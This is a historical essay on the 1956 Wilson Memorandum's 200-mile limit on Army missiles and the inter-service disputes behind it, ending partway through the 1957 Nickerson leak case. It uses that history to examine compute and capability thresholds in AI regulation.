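# The 1956 Wilson Memorandum's 200-mile missile limit and what it shows about compute and capability thresholds in AI regulation

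## Background: the services' dispute over missiles, and thresholds in AI rules

On 26 November 1956, US Secretary of Defense Charles E. Wilson issued a memorandum that divided weapons and missions among the armed services. The Wilson Memorandum barred the Army from planning to use surface-to-surface missiles, fired from the ground at targets on the ground, with ranges beyond about 200 miles. Within a year, President Dwight D. Eisenhower was backing an Army missile with a range well beyond the limit. The limit's early failure may hold lessons for rules on artificial intelligence. Some of these now take effect at a numerical threshold, usually the amount of computation used to develop a system and sometimes its score on a test.

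The 200-mile limit reflected a nine-year-old dispute among the armed services over which of them would fight the next war, and with whose money. Albertson's *1956*, a preface to the memorandum's text in the magazine *Army Aviation*, quotes an account that traces Wilson's decision to "intensifying differences among the armed Services".

### Three services and one budget

Until 1947 the Army and the Navy had separate departments, and the country's heavy bombers belonged to the Army. The National Security Act of 26 July 1947 made the Air Force a separate service and placed a new Secretary of Defense above all three. On the same day President Harry Truman issued an executive order assigning each service its functions, which were roughly land for the Army, sea for the Navy and air for the Air Force. Officials call such assignments "roles and missions". Wolf (1987), in *The United States Air Force*,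 a collection of the governing documents, notes that the Air Force took over jobs the older services had held, and that disputes followed it from then on. These disputes mattered because a service with a mission could ask for the weapons, people and money to carry it out.

The first secretary, James Forrestal, tried to settle the overlaps at two conferences in 1948. At Key West, Florida, the Air Force was given strategic air warfare, meaning the long-range bombing of an enemy's homeland, and a duty to support the Army. That support included interdiction, or attacks on enemy troops and supply lines behind the front. The Navy kept its aircraft for naval campaigns, and each service also took on "collateral" functions in which it would help the others. At Newport, Rhode Island, five months later, the service chiefs agreed that primary responsibility for a field did not exclude other services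 from it. Deveraux (2021), in *Whose Role is it Anyway?*, a master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College, argues that such inclusive phrases secured agreement but sacrificed clarity, since each service could interpret them to fit its own plans.

The ambiguity mattered because budgets were tight. Air Force Magazine's *The Establishment* (1957), adapted from the Air Force's own history, lists each service's new spending authority. In fiscal year 1950 the amounts were nearly equal, at $4.2 billion for the Army, $4.1 billion for the Navy and $4.7 billion for the Air Force. The Korean War raised all three, and in 1952 the Army and the Air Force each received about $22 billion. By 1957 the Air Force received $17.7 billion and the Army $7.8 billion.

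Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, intended something like that gap. He wanted a cheaper defence that relied on nuclear weapons, a policy called the New Look. His National Security Council wrote that October that it would consider them "as available for use as other munitions". This was awkward for the Army because at first only aircraft could deliver them. Air Force Magazine's *The Army's Atomic Dilemma* (1956), which firmly took the Air Force's side, concluded that infantry would no longer have to seize ground after a nuclear strike, only "occupy and police" it. On this view, the Army needed air weapons of its own to recover an offensive role.

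Army officers also had a military argument for missiles. General James Gavin, one of the service's leading advocates of nuclear weapons, held that troops under nuclear threat would have to spread out, making the battlefield some ten times deeper. Ordinary guns could no longer cover that depth, but missiles could. Missiles could also be used at night and in bad weather, when Air Force support might not come. Both accounts of the Army's motives are probably true.

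### Artillery or aircraft?

A guided missile can be launched from the ground like an artillery shell and reach the targets a bomber would. The argument over which of the two it resembled began before the Air Force became independent. Neufeld (1990), an official history of the Air Force's ballistic missiles, describes a 1946 exchange in the War Department. General Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces argued that missiles needed autopilots, remote controls and airfoils, all of which his organisation already developed and bought. Major General Henry Aurand, an ordnance officer, answered that missiles were basically rockets, and that an organisation concerned with pilots had a weak claim to them. By 1953 the Army was claiming every missile launched from the ground as an extension of its artillery.

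Michael Armacost, whose 1969 study of the missile rivalry is a source for Deveraux, thought the missile had features of both the aeroplane and the field gun. Its design did not settle which service should own it.

The two claims conflicted over range. Few airmen objected to a missile that flew 30 miles, since it did the work of a gun. At several hundred miles, a missile could hit the targets that the Air Force covered under interdiction. At 1,500 miles, it could reach the Soviet Union from a base in an allied country, and a nuclear warhead made even one such shot worth firing. The Air Force had another reason to worry. In early 1950 a Pentagon study group calculated that 30 to 50 percent of the bombers would be lost in an air offensive against the Soviet Union. If missiles took over part of the bombers' job, that part would go to whichever service owned the missiles.

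Jupiter and Thor were intermediate-range ballistic missiles (IRBMs). A ballistic missile burns its engine for the first part of its flight, then coasts to its target along an arc, much like an artillery shell.

| Missile | Developer | Approximate range | Position in November 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redstone | Army | 200 miles | In flight tests |
| Jupiter | Army, at first jointly with the Navy | 1,500 miles | In development |
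| Thor | Air Force | 1,500 miles | In development |
| Pershing | Army | 460 miles | Not yet begun |

None of the four missiles had reached troops when Wilson signed the memorandum, which counts against the popular claim that he took existing missiles from the Army. He also didn't cancel Jupiter, though Deveraux writes that the memorandum ended the Army's project. The Army lost the prospect of operating the missile. Neufeld records that after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Defense Department planned four squadrons of Jupiters and four of Thors, with the Air Force to deploy both.

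### The agreements of 1950 and 1954

The Air Force argued for a numerical limit on the other services' missiles well before 1956. In December 1949 Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson asked Stuart Symington, the Air Force's civilian head, to review every missile project and propose a joint programme. According to Neufeld, the Air Force used the review to accuse the Army and Navy of unlawful work on ground-launched missiles that could fly more than 500 miles. It argued that such missiles were strategic and therefore belonged to the Air Force. The review produced mostly a list of disagreements, and Johnson turned instead to a proposal from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the services' military heads.

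The chiefs' agreement of March 1950 assigned each missile according to the older weapon it would supplement or replace. The Army received ground-launched missiles that would "supplement, extend the capabilities of, or replace the fire of artillery". The Air Force received those that would do the same for its aircraft, except aircraft that supported ground troops. Later accounts differ on missiles that would replace these support aircraft. Deveraux says the two services shared them, while Wolf says they went to the Air Force. The chiefs did not specify how far the Army could "extend" artillery's capabilities.

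The 1950 wording left the range of Army missiles largely undecided, so the Army set its own requirements for three families of missile: 5 to 35 miles to support a corps, 20 to 150 miles to support a field army, which is a group of corps, and 150 to 750 miles to support a whole theatre of war. In 1951 the Air Force's chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, proposed that Army missiles should serve only a combat zone reaching 50 to 75 miles on either side of the front line.

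In January 1953, the Army asked to buy the Navy's Regulus, a missile with a maximum range of 500 miles. The Army and Navy chiefs approved, but Vandenberg objected that a 500-mile weapon could in no sense be an extension of artillery. Wilson, newly in office, passed the question to his director of guided missiles, Kaufman Keller, who refused the purchase in June, saying that Regulus was still in development. His decision left the boundary between the services' missile roles unchanged.

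Deveraux concludes that the 1950 agreement entitled the Army to ask, because it let each service judge what its functions required, subject to the chiefs' approval. He also finds a weakness in the Army's case that recurs throughout the dispute. Army officers could show that some service should be able to strike targets hundreds of miles behind the front, but they rarely showed why it should be the Army when the Air Force already had the task.

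The chiefs then tried again. General Lawton Collins, for the Army, argued against arbitrary limits on range because future battles would reach far behind the enemy's rear. General Nathan Twining, Vandenberg's successor, preferred to divide missiles by target, so that the Army could support its own manoeuvres and the Air Force would isolate the battlefield. In June 1954 the chiefs handed the drafting to a committee of three officers, one from each service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the resulting document in November 1954. It gave the Army missiles for use against "tactical targets" within the "zone of Army combat operations", but it defined neither phrase and gave no figure for range.

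The wording was vague because three rival services had to agree to it, not because it was badly drafted. General Maxwell Taylor, who joined the chiefs in 1955, later explained that one dissenting chief could hold up a question for long periods, and that the chiefs disliked sending split opinions to their civilian superiors, so they compromised or shelved the matter. A precise limit would have needed somebody with the authority to impose it on a service that objected.

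### How the Army came to build Jupiter

President Eisenhower had asked a panel of scientists under James Killian to study the danger of a Soviet surprise attack. In February 1955 the panel reported that long-range missiles had become vital to American security. It gave first priority to the intercontinental missile, which the Air Force was already developing. Because that missile would take years, the panel also recommended a shorter-range one that could be launched from land or ships.

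The Army saw an opening, and in March its staff asked the engineers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where Wernher von Braun led the work on the Redstone missile, whether they could build a missile with a range of 1,000 to 1,500 miles. The engineers thought they could. The longest range in any Army requirement was 750 miles, which the service had not yet achieved. General Matthew Ridgway, then Army chief of staff, suggested extending Redstone's range to 500 miles instead. He retired in June, and by July von Braun was proposing a 1,500-mile missile.

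The Defense Department was weighing five ways to build an IRBM, none of them the Army's. Army officials attacked the alternatives and offered their own team, which had experience, facilities and parts to reuse. In November 1955 the department settled on two programmes. It gave IRBM number one, which became Thor, to the Air Force, and number two, Jupiter, to the Army and Navy jointly, with the Secretary of the Navy as chairman. Jupiter was intended mainly for ships. The department reasoned that it could also serve as a land-based alternative to Thor, since a ship-based missile would have to pass through a land-launched stage anyway.

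Eisenhower gave his formal approval on 21 December 1955, but told Wilson in a memorandum, which Deveraux quotes, that he did so "with some qualms". The services had a poor record of coordination. He suspected that a quarrel over who should have the missile had already wasted the months from August to November, and he expected more of the same. He relied on Wilson's assurance that the differences were over and that two programmes would bring the benefits of competition.

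Deveraux holds that ambiguous guidance let the Army pursue Jupiter, which seems right but incomplete. The 1954 wording explains why no rule stopped the Army from applying. The approval itself owed at least as much to alarm about Soviet missiles and to the Navy's need for a partner, and those pressures might have prevailed even if the guidance had been clearer.

Eisenhower's doubts soon grew. In March 1956 he asked why the Army should have a 1,500-mile missile when it lacked the equipment to see what it was hitting. In April he put the question to Taylor, who conceded that "the Army had no clear proposals for using it at this time" but asked him not to shut the Army out. Eisenhower replied that he disliked one service duplicating another's function merely because it did not trust the other to perform it. Taylor was bolder in public, defining the Army's role in an interview as destroying enemy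 ground forces "wherever found". Air Force Magazine seized on the definition, observing that it made the whole world the battlefield.

### Training compute, benchmarks and thresholds

People who write rules for AI have to decide which systems a rule covers. They are interested in numerical thresholds partly because words such as "advanced" or "dangerous" are as easy to stretch as "tactical" was.

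The systems in question are mostly large models. A model here is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text sensibly, including by answering questions and writing software. Developers then usually train it further on examples and feedback to make it more useful.

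All of this is arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operations: additions, multiplications and the like on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. It is a total, like the miles on a car's odometer. (Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed.) For the commonest kind of language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

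training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token: two, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who doesn't know those figures can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

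A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models, such as several hundred science questions with known answers or a batch of software faults to repair. Because the tasks stay the same, testers can compare models. A model's score also depends on how testers word the instructions, how many attempts they allow and what tools they let the model use.

A regulator worried that some models could help people make biological weapons would ideally write a rule that covers exactly those models. But nobody can tell which models those are before they are built, and finding out afterwards takes expensive tests that experts may disagree about. The makers of thousands of small models also want to know whether the rule applies to them, and a numerical threshold lets them find out quickly. Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it in advance from the plan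 for the training run, and because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Large runs are also expensive, so a high enough threshold exempts students and small firms.

A threshold is a number at which a legal duty, ban or permission begins or ends. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, and a capability threshold is a level of ability in a system, measured directly or by a test such as a benchmark. The 200-mile limit was also a threshold, because the Army's permission ended there.

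Such numbers are usually proxies, meaning easily measured quantities that rule-makers use in place of what a rule is really about. Symington was already treating range this way in 1950. He cared about whether a missile did the Air Force's job, and he took a range of more than 500 miles as the sign that it did. A compute threshold involves two substitutions, because training compute stands in for what a model can do, and what it can do stands in for the harm that might follow. A benchmark score measures what a model can do more directly, but still imperfectly, and developers can't get one until they have a model to test.

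## How the 200-mile line was drawn

Wilson addressed his memorandum to the Armed Forces Policy Council, a committee of the Defense Department's senior civilians and officers, and sent copies to Congress and the press. He ruled on five disputes: the Army's use of aircraft, the adequacy of the Air Force's transport fleet, air defence, the Air Force's support of the Army in battle, and the IRBM. The 200-mile limit takes up a few sentences, divided between the rulings on battlefield support and the IRBM, and the two passages restrict different activities.

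### What the Army could still do

In his ruling on battlefield support, Wilson let the Army keep developing surface-to-surface missiles for its own operations. It had to design and programme them (enter them in the forward plans on which budgets are based) for use against tactical targets no more than 100 miles beyond the front lines. He derived "a range limitation of about 200 miles on the design criteria" from that distance.

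In the IRBM ruling, Wilson made the Air Force solely responsible for using land-based IRBMs and the Navy solely responsible for using ship-based ones. He then told the Army not to plan "at this time" for the operational use of the IRBM or of "any other missiles with ranges beyond 200 miles". This limit lacks the "about" in the design limit, so a missile that flew 210 miles might have met the design limit even though the Army couldn't plan to use it. Albertson's reprint omits the word "not", which turns the ban into an instruction to plan for these missiles.

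Wilson wrote that the ban did not prohibit "limited feasibility studies" of longer-range missiles, though he did not define "limited". He also let Jupiter, Thor and other competing weapons keep their fiscal year 1957 funding until the department finished a technical evaluation, but he assigned the next year's budget for land-based IRBMs to the Air Force. The Army's engineers could therefore continue to build Jupiter, even though the Army could not plan to use it. Wilson saw no contradiction in this, writing that a service's development of a weapon "does not in itself predetermine its use".

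Wilson's order did not give the Air Force and Navy the development of every guided missile with a range above 200 miles, although TIME reported in December 1956 that it had in effect done so. The mistake is understandable because a service has trouble keeping money for a weapon it is not allowed to plan to use, and Wilson had already moved the following year's budget. TIME's *The Big Miss in Missiles*, published in 1957, was closer to the order's text. It described the Army as continuing to develop its IRBM in the hope that somebody would later broaden its mission.

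The limit was also a rule for peacetime. Wilson's assignments governed what the services designed, bought and prepared for, which was what the services were quarrelling about. He wrote that the assignments did not settle which weapons a field commander could use in a war.

The ruling favoured the Army below 200 miles. Wilson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to recommend how many of the Air Force's tactical wings the department could eliminate as Army missiles took over part of their work. The limit also did not affect the Corporal missile, which the Army had deployed by the beginning of 1955. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1955 and 1956, the missile's range was 75 to 100 miles.

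### Exceptions, and who could grant them

In the same document, Wilson also limited Army aeroplanes to 5,000 pounds empty and helicopters to 20,000. But under the text printed by the Department of Defense, the Secretary could grant "specific exceptions" for specific aircraft and purposes, after considering what the Army needed and what the Air Force could already do. Wilson gave the example of five De Havilland transport aeroplanes, which he had just approved the Army to buy for testing.

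The missile passages contain no such power. They exempt feasibility studies from the limit, but give nobody a way to permit a particular missile to exceed it. This may have been an oversight, or Wilson may have thought a waiver clause unnecessary, since he had issued the limit on his own authority and could change it whenever he liked. The words "at this time" suggest that he expected to review it. In practice, an Army officer could apply under the rule for a heavier aeroplane, but had to ask the Secretary to depart from the rule for a 300-mile missile.

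For air defence, Wilson relied much less on a number. He gave the Army "point defence", the protection of particular cities and installations, and the Air Force "area defence", the interception of bombers far from any one target. He admitted that nobody could define these terms precisely, so his working test was where a missile got its guidance information. A point-defence missile got it from radar near the launcher, while an area-defence missile normally got it from a wide warning network. He then assigned missiles by name, giving two versions of Nike and the land-based Talos to the Army and Bomarc to the Air Force. He also gave a range of about 100 nautical miles, but as the distance to which the technology of the time justified developing point-defence missiles.

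The Secretary of Defense would decide all these matters after considering the recommendations of the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the services. For surface-to-surface missiles, range would have been his only criterion, but the memorandum does not define range or provide a way to measure it.

### One hundred miles forward and one hundred back

Wilson explained the 200-mile limit as the sum of two distances. He wanted Army missiles to hit targets up to 100 miles beyond the front, and he assumed their launchers would be in the combat zone, which normally extended about 100 miles behind the front.

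The sum depends on where the launcher stands. For a missile fired straight ahead at its full range,

depth of strike beyond the front = range − launcher's distance behind the front

A launcher at the back of the combat zone, 100 miles from the front, needs a range of 200 miles to reach the far edge of the permitted target area, and a launcher closer to the front needs less. Two hundred miles is therefore the smallest range that lets a launcher anywhere in the combat zone hit every permitted target. With a limit of 150 miles, the Army would have had to keep its launchers within 50 miles of the front to reach the same targets.

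The 200-mile limit let the Army place launchers behind the front, but it also let a launcher near the front hit targets much more than 100 miles past it. To prevent such strikes wherever the launcher stood, Wilson would have had to set the limit at 100 miles, and a missile with that range could have covered the whole target area only from the front line. No single range limit could give the Army full coverage from behind the front and also keep its missiles out of the Air Force's territory.

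| Missile's range | Launcher's distance behind the front | Deepest strike beyond the front | Within the 100-mile target area? | Within the 200-mile limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 miles | 100 miles | 100 miles | Yes | Yes |
| 200 miles | 10 miles | 190 miles | No | Yes |
| 500 miles | 400 miles | 100 miles | Yes | No |
| 500 miles | 10 miles | 490 miles | No | No |

The range limit could therefore exclude missiles that fit the Army's role and allow others that exceeded it. A 500-mile missile based 400 miles behind the front would have stayed within the role Wilson allowed the Army, but the limit excluded it. A 200-mile missile close to the front met the limit, yet it could hit targets 90 miles inside the area he had reserved for the Air Force.

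There is a good argument for limiting range, because launchers can move. A launcher 400 miles behind the front one week can be 10 miles behind it the next, and a 500-mile missile fired from there reaches 490 miles into enemy territory. A rule-maker who distrusts a military service's intentions will therefore look at the most its weapon can do. Range was also known earlier. Engineers settled a missile's approximate range during design, in time for the budget, whereas a commander in some future war would decide where to put the launcher. Wilson stated the real concern, the depth of the target, alongside the range, but an official in 1956 could use only the range to decide whether to approve a design.

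The printed texts of the memorandum differ on where Wilson presumes the missiles will be. Albertson's version and the passage quoted in the Joint Chiefs of Staff history have "within" the combat zone, while another official printing has "behind" it. "Within" fits the arithmetic better, because launchers behind the zone would be more than 100 miles from the front, and a 200-mile missile could not reach the far edge of the target area from there.

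The official history records no calculation for either 100-mile distance, the one behind the front or the one beyond it. The distance behind the front had a precedent in a 1952 agreement about Army aircraft, which normally extended the combat zone 50 to 100 miles back but set no forward boundary. For missiles, the Air Force argued that ground forces could not readily exploit an explosion more than 100 miles beyond the front. Troops would arrive too late to benefit from it. This reasoning is sensible, but it supports only a rough distance, and in 1951 the Air Force had itself proposed 50 to 75 miles.

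### Which miles, and with what load?

Wilson gave the missile limit in "miles", though he wrote "nautical miles" in his ruling on air defence. He probably meant ordinary, or statute, miles, but missile engineers often worked in nautical miles. *History of the Redstone Missile System* (Bullard, 1965), an Army account, tabulates the range requirements of the programme that produced Redstone in nautical miles. A nautical mile is about 1.15 statute miles, so a limit of 200 nautical miles would be 230 statute miles.

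The difference mattered for Redstone, whose range is given as 175 miles in some places and about 200 in others. These may well be the same figure, since 175 nautical miles is 201 statute miles. If so, the Army's largest missile in testing was at the limit in statute miles and comfortably inside it in nautical miles. An earlier report in TIME described what was probably Redstone, a missile the Army was already using and had built with the help of the German V-2 engineers, as having a range "well exceeding 200 miles". But that report came from a press conference at which General Taylor was promoting the Army's progress, so the engineering figures are more reliable.

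Even with the unit settled, a missile has no single range. How far it flies depends on its fuel, the weight of its warhead and any extra stages. In September 1956, two months before Wilson's order, the Army fired a three-stage test rocket called Jupiter-C, and TIME cited a trade editor's report that it flew 3,300 miles. Its first stage was a modified Redstone. Redstone had a range of 200 miles with a warhead, but Jupiter-C could fly much farther with two more stages and a light load. Bullard also traces Redstone to a preliminary study for a 500-mile missile. The Army had not designed Redstone to fit the limit, and 200 miles was not the farthest the basic rocket could go.

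### Quarles's proposal

The number came from Donald Quarles, the civilian Secretary of the Air Force. On 14 August 1956 he sent Wilson a memorandum with his own solutions to several disputes with the Army, noting that they did not necessarily reflect the views of General Twining, his chief of staff. He proposed to limit Army surface-to-surface missiles to 200 miles. His reasoning, which Wilson adopted, was that this range would let the missiles be placed a suitable distance behind the front and still reach 100 miles beyond it.

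Quarles wanted a stricter limit on the Army than Wilson eventually set. He thought the Army should stop developing any missile that could fly more than 200 miles, except where the Navy needed one for its ships. He rejected the argument that the Army's Jupiter was useful insurance in case the Air Force's Thor failed, answering that the Air Force was now clearly ahead and that the Army's programme had to be dropped to save money. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, however, nobody had yet fired a Thor, even on a test stand, while the Army was about to start flight tests of Jupiter components.

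Wilson sent the proposal to the Joint Chiefs three days later. It went first to their Joint Strategic Plans Committee, where planners from the three services prepared papers for the chiefs. The Air Force's planner argued that the 1954 assignment was so general that each service could interpret it for itself, and that only a specific limit would prevent costly duplication. He also argued that a strike more than 100 miles beyond the front was interdiction, and therefore the Air Force's job. Twining would support his case in October.

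That was a serious argument because the earlier wording had failed to stop three services from claiming the same weapons, and the money was running out. In March Wilson had told Eisenhower that he was finding it very difficult to keep the department's spending within its estimates, and that the services were spending a great deal on research and development. A number would at least let the department reject a proposal before paying for it.

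The fullest version of the case against duplication appeared in June 1957 in Air & Space Forces Magazine, then called Air Force Magazine. *The Great Missile Hoax* accepted that when a weapon is very hard to build, it is worth paying for two programmes, provided that they take competing technical approaches and that each can contribute something in time. According to the article, Thor and Jupiter did not meet these conditions. They had the same required range and the same warhead, and both used an engine that the Air Force had developed and largely paid for. Jupiter would end up very similar to Thor but arrive later, and would use up money and scarce scientists in the meantime. The Army also had no mission of its own for such a missile, because its part in the programme had rested on the Navy's need for one.

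The article is partisan, and some of it is guesswork, including its prediction that the Army would have to copy Thor's airframe. But its point about the shared engine was strong, because a fault in that engine would delay both programmes, so the second would offer little protection if the first ran into trouble. Eisenhower sided with the Air Force on whether the Army needed such a missile. At a May 1957 press conference, reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he repeated in public his doubt from the year before that the Army could observe what a missile hit at such a distance.

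These arguments count against a second 1,500-mile missile, but they do little to show that the Army should stop at 200 miles. The Army wanted missiles with ranges of 150 to 750 miles for theatre support, and most of that range was above the limit. At those distances, the Air Force had no equivalent of Thor for an Army missile to duplicate. It argued that its aircraft already had the job of interdiction and that ground forces couldn't make use of an explosion so far away.

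### The Army's objections, and a warning from the planners

At first the Army and Navy planners opposed any "arbitrary" limit. They maintained that future ground combat would require weapons with considerably longer range than the Army then had. They wanted these to be guided missiles under Army control, which they considered more accurate and dependable than Air Force fighter-bombers. Taylor had made a similar argument to Eisenhower in April, when he predicted that missiles would take over close air support. He wanted the Army to decide which missiles it could best use.

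This answered the Air Force on effectiveness, because the Army could fire a missile under its own command without an airman first agreeing that the target mattered. It did not settle the point about duplication. An Army missile that could do the fighter-bombers' work would duplicate them unless the department also cut the fighter-bombers. Wilson evidently saw this, so he asked for a list of tactical wings to eliminate.

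The Army, which already worked under a range limit, also doubted that range was the right test. Since November 1954 the department had allowed the Army air-defence missiles of up to 50 miles' range and reserved longer-range ones for the Air Force. Within months the rule ran into difficulty over Talos, an anti-aircraft missile that the Navy had designed to fly 65 miles and later extended to 100. Both the Army and the Air Force wanted the land-based version. Army officials called the 50-mile rule "purely a short-term development approach" and said that they always planned to extend range. General Ridgway, then the Army's chief, argued that range could not distinguish a replacement for an anti-aircraft gun from a replacement for a fighter aircraft.

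Wilson upheld the rule in June 1955 and transferred Talos to the Air Force. The Army reopened the question the next spring. By August 1956 Quarles himself was proposing to double the Army's allowance to 100 miles, and in November Wilson gave the land-based Talos back to the Army.

On 29 August the Joint Strategic Plans Committee reported on these air-defence missiles. Its members disagreed three ways about who should have them, but they agreed that an arbitrary range limit could not be a satisfactory permanent solution. A missile designed for exactly the permitted range would almost certainly fly farther once fully developed. It would be unreasonable to take it from the service that had built it just because it exceeded the limit, so the department would have to amend the policy or grant an exception.

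The Air Force's planner joined in this conclusion in the same month he argued for a 200-mile limit on surface-to-surface missiles. He could have defended both, because a temporary rule may be worth having and the Air Force's immediate worry was Jupiter, whose range exceeded the limit by 1,300 miles. But the planners' reasoning applied just as well to a Redstone that later flew 250 or 300 miles. The proposal Wilson received had no procedure for that case, and he did not add one.

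### Four statements and a decision

The Navy then changed sides, accepting a limit on Army missiles of about 200 to 250 miles before the chiefs discussed the planners' report. The official history attributes the 250-mile figure to the Navy and the 200-mile figure to Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, though some later writing credits Radford with the 250. The extra 50 miles would have been useful to the Army because in 1955 the Continental Army Command, which worked out what weapons the service needed, had proposed a 250-mile medium-range missile.

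The chiefs could not agree on a joint paper, so on 25 October they sent Wilson four separate statements. Twining and Radford each recommended a limit of 200 miles. Admiral Arleigh Burke, for the Navy, recommended 200 to 250, and Taylor opposed any limit.

They disagreed more about which services should use the IRBM. Radford and Twining said the Air Force and the Navy should. Taylor, who had held a year earlier that all three services needed it, now said the Army and the Navy should. He argued that land-based missiles would be safe from attack only if they were mobile and widely dispersed in rough country, and that only the Army could deploy them that way. Burke wanted to emphasize a missile designed for ships, which the other two services might later adapt. But none of the four thought it was time to stop developing either Thor or Jupiter.

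That point of agreement probably explains why Wilson's order was odd. He accepted Quarles's range limit but refused his request to end the Army's longer-range work, so the Army could still develop missiles that it was barred from planning to use.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff history counts six disputes over service roles that Wilson had to settle because the chiefs were divided. He adopted Radford's recommendation in four and part of it in the other two. Radford, the chairman, was the only member who did not head a service, so Wilson could treat him as speaking for a broader interest. The history gives more weight to Wilson's personal confidence in Radford and to Radford's grasp of what Eisenhower's administration wanted. Taylor had some reason to see Radford as an opponent, since he had also sided with the Air Force against an Army IRBM in 1955.

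The official history records no study that compared 200 miles with 150, 250 or 300. The 200-mile figure was simple to derive, had the chairman's support, and was acceptable to the Navy.

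## What happened to the limit between 1956 and 1958

The Army had argued against any range limit before the memorandum set one at 200 miles. Within fourteen months, it had permission to develop a missile with more than twice that range. The lesson for AI regulation depends on whether the Army got round the rule, broke it or persuaded somebody to change it, and on whether anyone formally withdrew the limit.

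### Responses and endings

An organisation that dislikes a threshold has several options besides quietly obeying it. Avoidance means lawfully arranging a product or activity to fall on the less strictly regulated side of the threshold, for example by giving a missile a smaller fuel tank so that it flies only 195 miles and stays under a 200-mile limit. Relabelling means changing a product's description but not the product, for example by calling a long-range missile a research rocket. Whether this is lawful depends on what the rule covers and whether the new description is true. Evasion means breaking the rule and concealing or misreporting the breach, for example by recording a 300-mile flight as 190 miles. Open lobbying means asking the authority to change the rule, which an organisation can do while still obeying it.

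Evasion and avoidance call for different remedies. Inspectors can catch evasion, but they can't stop avoidance, because the product complies with the limit. They also can't stop AI developers from keeping a model's training compute just under a threshold.

Authorities can also loosen or remove a threshold in several ways. A waiver lets one case exceed a threshold that otherwise stays in force. A relaxation changes the number for everyone, say from 200 miles to 500. A replacement substitutes a different test, such as how far beyond the front a missile's targets lie. In a rescission, the authority that made the rule formally withdraws it. After a waiver for one 460-mile missile, an Army officer who wanted another would have to ask again, but after a rescission he would not. The Army could have got Pershing in any of these ways, so the missile's existence does not show that anyone rescinded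 the limit.

### Building a missile for the Air Force

The Army's largest project affected by the limit was Jupiter, a missile Wilson had let the Army develop but not plan to use. By the end of 1956 the Navy, whose ships had been the original reason for Jupiter, had left the programme to build Polaris, a smaller solid-fuel missile for submarines and ships. The only remaining user was the Air Force, which had its own missile, Thor.

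The Air Force was slow to help. In December the Army Ballistic Missile Agency, which ran the work at Redstone Arsenal, asked several times what the Air Force required of Jupiter, without success. The Defense Department also sent back the Army's missile construction projects to be justified again under the 200-mile limit. The limit therefore hampered even work that Wilson had allowed.

The Army carried on partly because it hoped for a wider mission, but also because the department wanted it to. In the spring of 1957 Wilson still planned to fund both missiles until he was confident that one would work. In August he asked Major General Ben Schriever of the Air Force, Major General John Medaris of the Army and his own missiles assistant, William Holaday, to choose one, but they could not. By October, TIME reported, each missile had flown about half a dozen times, at $6 million a firing, and the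 committee wanted more tests. After Sputnik the department decided to deploy both. *Air Force Roles and Missions* (Trest 1998), an official history, records that both went to the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range striking force, when they became operational in 1958.

The work was expensive for the Army, which would not operate what it developed. Deveraux cites an estimate that missiles and nuclear weapons took nearly half of the Army's 1957 research and development budget, compared with 4.5 percent for new vehicles and 4.3 percent for artillery.

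The Army complied with Wilson's order in building Jupiter. The missile kept its 1,500-mile range, so the Army was not avoiding the limit, and the department was paying for the work, so there was nothing to hide. However, the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* for 16 August 1957 records Wilson telling Eisenhower that the Army thought of these missiles as large mortars and was therefore "operating these missile units, even though on a sub rosa basis", meaning secretly.

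Wilson's remark is weak evidence that Army officers were secretly forming units for a missile they had no permission to plan for, which would have been evasion. The President's son, Major John Eisenhower, drafted the record four days after the meeting, and it paraphrases Wilson without naming a unit, a missile or a date. Wilson was talking about how the Army had come to work on long-range missiles, so he may have meant the time before his order. In any case, no Jupiter was ready for a unit to operate.

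### The publicity campaign and Colonel Nickerson

Army officers also objected in public. *The Great Missile Hoax*, the June 1957 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained of a "rolling publicity barrage" meant to persuade Congress and the public that the Army's battlefield was at least 1,500 miles deep. The article is partisan against the Army, but its report that General Taylor had announced he would abide by Wilson's decision is easy to believe because it reflects well on the Army.

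Colonel John Nickerson, field coordinator for the Army's missile agency, went much further. He had won two Silver Stars in the Second World War and held a master's degree in rocket science. In December 1956 he wrote a paper disputing Wilson's ruling, "Considerations on the Wilson Memorandum". He wanted the country to adopt Jupiter, which he thought more promising than Thor.

TIME's *The Nickerson Case* lists the people who, according to the charges, received the paper from Nickerson. Two were businessmen who worked at Redstone Arsenal, one for Reynolds Metals and the other for the Radio Corporation of America. The others were Erik Bergaust, managing editor of the magazine *Missiles and Rockets*, and the Washington columnist Drew Pearson. Several Alabama congressmen also had copies. According to the charges, the documents contained secret information about the missile programme.

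The leak was soon discovered. Bergaust did not want to keep the papers and returned them by registered mail. Pearson's assistant took another copy to the Pentagon, hoping to provoke a rebuttal from the Air Force, but the Air Force told the Army, which confiscated the copy. Wilber Brucker, the Secretary of the Army, personally collected the congressmen's copies on Capitol Hill, and military police searched Nickerson's house from attic to basement.

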